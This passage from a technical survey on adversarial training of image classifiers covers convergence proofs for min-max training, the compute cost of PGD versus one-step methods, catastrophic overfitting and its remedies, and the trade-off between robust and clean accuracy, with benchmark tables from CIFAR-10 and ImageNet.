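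The proof constructs a loss that links the variables in a chain, so the algorithm can move the defender's variables away from zero only one at a time. Each stays at zero until information from the gradients has passed through a whole block of the attacker's variables. Without an attacker, the same kind of chain has no such blocks, so it takes fewer steps. The bound applies to algorithms that leave a variable at zero until its entry in some gradient is nonzero, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

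The table compares these figures with two other cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The middle row uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, with a difficulty parameter κ.

| Attacker's problem | Best known, exact gradients | Best known, noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 1/τ² | 1/τ⁴ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | κ/τ² | κ²/τ⁴ |
| Concave | 1/τ³ | 1/τ⁶ |

At τ = 0.01, a concave attacker raises the count from about 10⁴ to 10⁶ with exact gradients and from about 10⁸ to 10¹² with noisy ones. The comparison is rough because the measures of accuracy differ slightly between rows.

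Ordinary adversarial training is not in the concave class, since the logistic loss is convex in δ even for a linear classifier. The class does include problems where the attacker chooses from a fixed list of M perturbations, such as ten kinds of blur and noise. The attacker assigns them probabilities p₁ to p_M, and the loss is p₁f(θ, δ₁) + … + p_M f(θ, δ_M). This is linear in the probabilities, hence concave, and its maximum over them equals the highest loss on the list. If the network is smooth, the convergence proofs apply in full, but the guarantee covers only the listed perturbations.

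### A condition weaker than strong concavity

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition allows the attacker's loss to curve upwards in places, provided that it has no misleading flat spots. Formally, for some μ > 0 and every θ and δ,

½‖∇f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ(φ(θ) − f(θ, δ))

where the gradient is now with respect to δ. If the slope is zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so the attacker has reached the highest possible loss. Gradient ascent with suitable steps therefore always finds a worst perturbation, even if there are several. The difficulty parameter is κ = K/μ, where K again bounds how fast the gradients change.

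Under this condition, gradient descent-ascent finds stationary points of φ if the attacker's steps are large enough relative to the defender's. Ha (2026) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that the ratio of the attacker's step size to the defender's must be on the order of κ². With a ratio of lower order, the procedure can fail to reach a stationary point even with exact gradients. For κ = 100, the required ratio is 10,000, up to a constant factor.

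The attacker's steps overshoot and become unstable above a certain size, so reaching this ratio requires shrinking the defender's steps, which slows training. Ha proves that, for any fixed ratio and non-increasing step sizes, gradient descent-ascent needs on the order of κ²/τ² steps with exact gradients and, for small τ, κ⁴/τ⁴ with noisy ones. A smoothed variant from 2022 reaches the lower figures in the table. With exact gradients and κ = 100, it needs about a hundredth as many steps, a gap that tuning the simple method's step sizes cannot close.

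PGD training instead takes several attack steps before each weight update. Ha credits Nouiehed and colleagues (2019) with proving that this also finds an approximate stationary point under the PŁ condition, because each weight update is then a descent step on φ with a slightly inaccurate gradient.

The condition fails for the two-peaked loss δ² + 0.2δ, whose slope is zero at its minimum, δ = −0.1. Any local maximum lower than the global one also violates the condition. The closest thing to supporting evidence is the experiment with 100,000 restarts, in which the peaks that PGD found for each image had nearly the same height. But nearly equal heights are not enough for the theorem, and Ha's setting places no limit on δ, whereas a perturbation set is meant to limit it.

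### Covering the perturbation set with samples

Luo and colleagues avoid the need for concavity by drawing N perturbations from the set and minimising the highest loss among them. If every point of the set lies within a distance β of some sample, the highest sampled loss is below φ by at most a constant multiple of β.

To do better with the same samples, they use the slope at each one. If K̂ is larger than the constant that limits how fast the slope changes, the loss at any other point z is at least

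f(θ, δ) + ∇f(θ, δ)·(z − δ) − (K̂/2)‖z − δ‖²

The method replaces the loss at each sample with the highest value of this expression over z. For the loss δ² + 0.2δ with K̂ = 2.5, a sample at δ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.35, which the method replaces with 0.64. This is closer to the true maximum of 1.2 but still too low. Luo and colleagues prove that the error is at most K̂β², so halving the distance between samples cuts the bound to a quarter.

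The maximum over samples still has kinks where two samples tie. The method smooths them by replacing the maximum with μ·log(exp(q₁/μ) + … + exp(q_N/μ)), where the q's are the improved sample values and μ here is a small smoothing parameter. This overstates the maximum by at most μ·log N. Gradient descent on the smoothed function uses a weighted average of all the samples' gradients, with most of the weight on samples whose values are close to the maximum. Near a tie, it therefore mixes gradients much as DDi does. The algorithm adds samples and reduces μ as it runs, and it provably ends near a stationary point of the sampled problem. As the samples fill the set, such points approach stationary points of φ.

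The obstacle is the number of samples, since even a CIFAR-10 image has far too many possible perturbations to cover. The theory also requires a loss that is twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on logistic regression with two small datasets. The method suits attacks with a few parameters, such as a rotation angle and a shift, far better than attacks on every pixel.

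### Networks for which training provably works

Other proofs make assumptions about the network or the data and leave the attacker's problem unchanged. The simplest case is a loss that is convex in the weights for each fixed δ, as with a linear classifier. Here the usual recipe works despite ties because, as the ten-step example suggested, any one step may raise φ, but the weight updates offset such increases over many steps.

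To see this, let θ\* be the best weights, and let g be the gradient at the current weights θ and perturbation δ. Convexity gives

f(θ, δ) − f(θ\*, δ) ≤ g·(θ − θ\*)

A step of −ηg changes the squared distance to θ\* by −2ηg·(θ − θ\*) + η²‖g‖². So if the current loss is well above the loss of θ\* at the same δ, the step brings the weights closer to θ\*. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, this cannot happen too often. Adding up over T steps gives

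average loss under attack ≤ φ(θ\*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

where D is the initial distance to θ\* and G is the largest length of any gradient. With D = G = 1, η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the average is within 0.01 of the best possible robust loss.

The argument holds for any attack because it doesn't depend on δ being the worst perturbation. But the left-hand side is then only the loss that this attack reached, so the result is a guarantee about φ when the attack is exact and only a guarantee against weak attacks when it is weak.

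Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to very wide networks. When each layer has enough units, tiny changes to many weights can alter the output substantially, so the weights stay close to their random starting values. In that small region the output is almost linear in the weights, which makes the loss nearly convex in them. Training then brings the loss under the chosen attack close to the best robust loss available in the region. The proof assumes that the region contains a robust network, and guaranteeing this in theory can require layers far wider than any in use. The theorem explains why training can succeed on a non-convex loss, but it does not cover the robust image classifiers people train in practice, whose weights move well away from their starting values as the networks learn new features.

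Mianjy and Arora proved that the whole procedure succeeds for two-layer networks, without requiring a minimum width or special starting weights. Their proof includes the PGD attack, which uses their reflected loss, and gives explicit limits on the number of steps for both the attack and the training. The guarantee covers robust error on new inputs as well as on the training set. However, they assume that a linear classifier can separate the two classes, which is far from true of CIFAR-10. When the assumption holds, a linear classifier could replace the network, and the worst perturbation for a linear classifier has an exact formula.

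A last approach rewrites the training of a two-layer ReLU network as a convex problem. *Neural Networks Are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) showed how to do this without an attacker. Each hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit is linear in its weights, and the weights that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A convex program can include a separate unit for every possible pattern, with a penalty that sets most units to zero. Every local minimum of this program is global, and a wide enough network can reproduce its solution.

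Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi added an attacker in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022). Their version requires each unit to keep its on/off pattern under every allowed perturbation. For a unit with weights w that is on for the input x, the condition w·x ≥ 0 becomes w·x ≥ ε‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ limit, which is still convex. With the patterns fixed, the network is linear in δ, so the worst perturbation has the same kind of formula as for a linear classifier. The extra requirement excludes networks whose units switch on or off under attack. Some of those may have a lower robust loss, so the program's optimum is only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss.

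The number of patterns limits the method. For 100 examples with three input numbers each, a hidden unit without a bias term can produce up to 9,902 patterns, which a solver can handle. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the maximum has about 5,000 digits. Sampling a small share of the patterns keeps the problem convex and small enough to solve, but the solution is then the best only among networks that use the sampled patterns.

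## What it costs in computation, and how cheaper versions fail

Methods that provably find the best weights work only for small networks and datasets. For larger ones, the attack before each weight update takes most of the training time.

### Counting the passes

To compute a gradient, a program runs an image forward through the network to get the loss, then works backwards through the layers to get the slopes. An attack with K steps does this K times for each image, and the weight update does it once more. Training therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same images:

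| Training | Attack steps per image | Forward-backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
| 7-step PGD | 7 | 8 |
| 10-step PGD | 10 | 11 |
| Ten steps against each of nine wrong classes | 90 | 91 |

The last row is the BETA attack of Robey and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

Measured training times are close to this count. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with 7-step PGD, 6.9 times as long. The total training time also depends on the number of epochs (complete runs through the training data), which can differ between methods.

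### Reusing gradients

The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also return the input gradient at almost no extra cost. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't use this, because it finishes the attack before it touches the weights. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training updates both at once:

1. Start with the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run the batch with δ added, and compute the gradients for the weights and the input in one backward pass.
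3. Update the weights.
4. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to the perturbation set.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the batch has had m rounds, then move to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
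|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Eight rounds of free training differ from an eight-step attack because the weights change between rounds, so each step attacks a slightly different network. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, go further by keeping a separate perturbation for every training image and adjusting it from epoch to epoch. They prove convergence for losses that are convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation, but acknowledge that neural networks do not meet these conditions.

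### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to one-step attacks, which most researchers had given up on for training. Their "fast" training handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Add α = 1.25ε times the sign of the input gradient at x + δ.
3. Clip each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

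This takes two passes per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network reached 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after about six minutes of training on one graphics processor (GPU). Earlier work had reported 80 hours for PGD training.

Wong and colleagues got most of that speed-up from a different network, lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which allows training to finish in far fewer epochs. With the same changes, 7-step PGD took 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8.

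In longer runs with these changes, PGD produced the most robust network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
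| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Fast training matches the older PGD results but not the PGD results that Wong and colleagues obtained themselves, although they describe it as equally effective. It still produces real robustness. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within ε = 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

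### What problem fast training solves

A single step from a random point may end far from the worst perturbation, so it is unclear whether fast training solves the min-max problem at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, worked out which problem it does solve. Let δ₀ be the random start and s the sign of the input gradient there. The step returns the exact maximum, over the perturbation set, of

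s·(δ − δ₀) − ‖δ − δ₀‖²/(2α)

The slope of this function is s − (δ − δ₀)/α, which is zero at δ = δ₀ + αs. Clipping that point gives the best allowed δ. The attacker therefore maximises this simple function, while the defender minimises the real loss at the resulting δ. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another with a different objective.

The bilevel view adds a term to the weight gradient because changing the weights also changes δ, which changes the defender's loss. If δ is the only worst perturbation, this indirect effect is zero by Danskin's theorem. With a cruder attack it may not be zero, but differentiating through the attack's sign operation misses it, because a sign stays constant until it flips. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a smooth objective without the sign and derived a formula for the missing term.

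Fast-BAT reached 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.87% for fast training, but took 61 seconds per epoch instead of 23. At ε = 16/255, it reached 18.79% compared with 12.49%, and its clean accuracy was 24 percentage points higher.

### Fewer steps, or fewer attacked images

The number of attack steps can change during training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, use an attack in which each step moves δ part of the way towards the corner of the perturbation set given by the signs of the current gradient. The final δ is a weighted average of these corners. If every step moves towards the same corner, δ ends there and has the greatest possible ℓ2 length. If half of the signs flip between two equally weighted steps, the entries with flipped signs cancel and the length is 71% of the maximum.

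A length close to the maximum therefore means that the later steps pointed in nearly the same direction as the first, so one step would have worked nearly as well. At the start of each epoch, the method measures the average length over a few batches. If the average is below a threshold, the method adds two steps to the attack for the rest of the epoch. If the average is above the threshold, it halves the number of steps. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report training times similar to those of one-step methods and robustness closer to that of multi-step PGD.

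Attacking only some of the images also reduces computation. If a share p of them gets a K-step attack, training takes an average of 1 + pK passes per image, so attacking half the images with seven steps takes 4.5 passes instead of 8. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) counts passes the same way, with two for an attacked image and one for a clean image. The clean images contribute only their ordinary loss, so the objective becomes a mixture of clean and robust loss, which puts less weight on robustness.

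### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. Within an epoch or so, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10, around epoch 23 of FGSM training at ε = 8/255:

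| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. When it is 0.95, the gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the set, so one step finds a perturbation close to the worst. When it is 0.05, the two gradients are almost at right angles, and the gradient at the image is of little use for predicting the loss a distance ε away.

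The loss δ − δ², whose peak FGSM steps past, is a simple example of this kind of surface. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. After a collapse, PGD tends to find perturbations between the original image and the edge of the perturbation set, whereas in a network that has not collapsed it finds them near the edge. The training attack no longer does any harm, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

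The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

The usual training logs show no sign that a collapse is coming. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time. A weak multi-step attack didn't reveal the problem either, since accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed. Pan counts a run as collapsed if accuracy under 10-step PGD falls by more than 30 points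 in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

### What triggers the collapse

Large perturbations most clearly trigger the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and 2-step PGD also collapsed, at larger values of ε. Long training also triggers the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

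Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps because it gives the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners of the perturbation set, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. A step from a random point leaves many entries short of the limit, and the typical change per entry (the root mean square) is

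√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the formula gives about 7.1/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as fast training, with 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60%. The formula also fits the failure at α = 16/255 in Wong and colleagues' results, because a step of 2ε moves every entry of the perturbation to the limit and cancels the benefit of the random start.

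*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps a network recover after a collapse begins. In its experiments, a network trained with plain FGSM, plus a few batches of PGD at each sign of collapse, collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Fast training without the PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, since smaller perturbations could make collapses both rarer and easier to reverse.

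### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Later papers study what the network learns when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examined features that help to recognise several classes at once, and found that the network loses almost all of them during the collapse. This loss could be a consequence of the collapse as easily as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which someone has trained to respond to a hidden pattern. In this comparison, the perturbation made by the training attack is the hidden pattern. This fits the older observation that networks can predict the correct label from an FGSM perturbation.

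Pan kept a running average of the weights. This average barely changed during the collapse, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed at 44% to 46%. Pan then evaluated networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the average and the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

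The near-constant loss may depend on the training set-up. Pan trained with strongly softened labels, which limit how far the loss can fall. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse, which would normally come with a much lower loss.

### Remedies and their price

The remedy that needs the least computation is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack fell suddenly. For FGSM without a random start, this raised final robust accuracy from 0% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early. Pan's result with 3-step PGD suggests using more than five steps for this check.

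Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss equal to 1 minus the gradient alignment. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training was about three times slower than with FGSM because the weight update needs the gradient of a gradient. Other methods adjust the attack. *SORA* (2026) describes some that use stronger starting noise, and one that sets the step size for each image based on how well the noise aligns with the gradient.

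Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same network, the same 100 epochs and no extra data. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| Random start (Wong and colleagues) | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
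| Stronger starting noise (N-FGSM) | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| Start from stored perturbations (FGSM-PGI) | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 |
| Remove label information (LIET) | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| Penalise differences between clean and attacked outputs (NuAT) | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

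Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because Pan and Yao tested each run at its best point on held-out images. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD. But the one-step methods used averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where averaging adds six points and takes about 1% more time. None of the one-step methods beats that row on CIFAR-10, though several come within a point of it in less than half the time.

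Some of the methods have drawbacks that don't appear on CIFAR-10. NuAT reached only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.9%. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD. LIET came within half a point of PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets and took 33% to 40% as long.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. The check adds no computation if training already measures this accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Pan's one-step method collapsed in half of its runs without the resets and in none of four runs with them. With the resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

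The evidence for the resets is still limited. Only one of the four runs triggered any, and Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The outcome also depends on the threshold. One run ended at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one epoch later. Resetting also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

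### Compute budgets at scale

The first multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet needed computing clusters. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one group used 53 GPUs in 2018 for 10-step attacks, which took 11 times the computation of ordinary training. Another used 128 GPUs in 2019 for 30-step attacks, which took 31 times the computation. Free training then produced a network with 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 in about two days on four GPUs, and fast training matched that accuracy in 12 hours, also on four GPUs. The earlier runs trained against attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, so they are not directly comparable with these two.

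A larger network can be a better use of computation than a more accurate attack. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Free training of a 50-layer network took 3,016 minutes and gave 31.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Training the same network with 2-step PGD raised this to 36.4% but took 10,435 minutes. Free training of a 152-layer network reached 36.0% in roughly 7,200 minutes.

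Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly and level off at about 90%. They also indicate that earlier record-holding networks could have been as robust with less computation if it had been divided better between network size and data.

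### Choosing the number of steps

With a fixed budget, every extra attack step means fewer epochs or a smaller network. These results suggest the following procedure for image classifiers:

1. Time one ordinary epoch and work out how many epochs the budget allows for each K. A budget of 240 ordinary epochs allows 120 epochs with K = 1, 80 with K = 2, 30 with K = 7, or 21 with K = 10.
2. Choose the largest K, up to about 10, that leaves enough epochs for training to finish. Wong and colleagues' 7-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs and 50.7% in 40. Beyond ten steps, Wang and colleagues found little or no gain.
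3. Set the step size so that K steps can cross the whole perturbation set, which means Kα of at least 2ε. This rule does not apply to K = 1, where a step of 2ε causes collapse and 1.25ε from a random start is safer.
4. If only K = 1 fits the budget, add one of the remedies above and plan for several runs, since results can vary widely between them. For ε well above 8/255, a random start alone is not enough.
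5. Keep a running average of the weights whatever the value of K.
6. After each epoch, measure accuracy under both FGSM and 10-step PGD on about 1,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the PGD check adds about 10% to the cost of one-step training and less than 3% to that of 7-step training.
7. If PGD accuracy drops sharply while FGSM accuracy holds or rises, return to weights from before the drop and continue with a larger K.
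8. Before spending more on attack steps, try spending the same amount on a larger network.
9. Compare the finished networks under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET beat averaged PGD by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but was half a point behind under AutoAttack.

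## What it gains, and what it takes in accuracy, data and model size

Mądry and colleagues replaced ordinary training with PGD training on CIFAR-10, which raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later work has improved both the accuracy under attack and the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, mainly by using more data and larger networks.

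### How the record rose

The network that Mądry and colleagues released has an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. The table adds some of the CIFAR-10 figures that Croce and colleagues list on RobustBench for ε = 8/255. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is a multiplier for its width.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
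| 2019 | Separate term for stability (TRADES) | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, with extra images | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation, with extra images | 70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Images from a better generative model | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network | 70-16, modified | 93.27% | 71.07% |
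| 2024 | Larger network, more generated images | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra images made the largest difference. The 70-16 network of 2020 reached 57.14% robust accuracy without them, while a much smaller 28-10 network trained with them reached 62.76%. Generated images later replaced them. With generated images, the robust accuracy of the 70-16 architecture rose from 64.20% to 66.10% during 2021, and to 70.69% in 2023.

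The current leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million samples, using 300 million different generated images. They still used the TRADES objective from 2019 and a 10-step attack. They also trained a 79-million-parameter network that reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 267-million-parameter network in the table, using the same amount of training computation.

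Without the additional data, progress has been much slower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 87.57% clean accuracy and 48.18% under AutoAttack for plain PGD training of a 34-10 network. RobustBench lists 53.42% for a wider network whose plain PGD training stopped at the right moment.

The record has stood since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no newer model on RobustBench. The paper does give a higher figure, 75.28% under AutoAttack, for a network altered with *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a trained network's internal features. RobustBench lists that network at 73.10%, probably because a stronger attack than AutoAttack lowered the figure. Both MeanSparse networks in RobustBench's top seven rank below the unmodified networks they started from.

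### The price in clean accuracy

The gap on RobustBench understates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. The current leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same list, but that network is a 28-10 model trained without generated images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with several ordinary baselines. The third column below includes only models with a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

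| Benchmark | Mean robust accuracy, all models | Mean clean loss, same architecture | Mean clean loss, ten most robust models against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 76.36% | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 53.44% | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 46.69% | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 32.12% | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |

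The figures for ordinary networks come from published papers with different training recipes, so differences of a point or so mean little. The accuracy loss is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, so the CIFAR-10 loss is a poor guide to harder tasks. Some recent entries reduce the loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One such hybrid has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

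### The case that the loss is inherent

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

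A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Robustness thus lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

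Combining the features differently does not avoid the trade-off. The attack makes an input with a correct strong feature indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class with an incorrect one. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and b its error rate on the rest. The clean error is e = 0.05a + 0.95b. The classifier is right about attacked inputs only where it would be wrong about the unaltered inputs they resemble, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95a + 0.05b, which cannot exceed 19e. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. Unlimited training data would not change these limits.

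Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES by splitting robust error into natural and boundary error. In these terms, the conflict is that training can lower the boundary error while raising the natural error, as it does in the example. But the split is an identity, so it does not imply that one error must rise when the other falls. The TRADES network in the first table has a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 31.8%. The 2024 leader has lower errors of 6.3% and 20.0%, but only with far more data and a larger network.

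### The case that it is not

In Tsipras's data the bell curves overlap, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212, more than three times 0.062, the largest distance at which perturbations of size ε = 0.031 could make two images identical. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet also had wide gaps, as did SVHN after they removed three duplicate or noisy images.

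If the classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. An attacked image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. They found large gaps between training and test accuracy in robust networks, and showed that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could narrow them.

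The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to learn it from 50,000 images. Constructing it as the proof does requires knowing every possible image of each class. The measurements show that test images lie far from training images of other classes, but some may be just as far from the training images of their own class.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training methods cause some of the loss in clean accuracy. The experiment trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified "boundary" images, which the network classified correctly but an attack of only ε/10 could make it misclassify. Shrinking the training perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy, whereas shrinking them on the other images made the network much less robust.

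Their training method uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, it attacks two augmented versions of an image and blends the results. It then penalises the network if its output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than 14 related methods on three datasets, which shows that at least part of the accuracy loss is avoidable.

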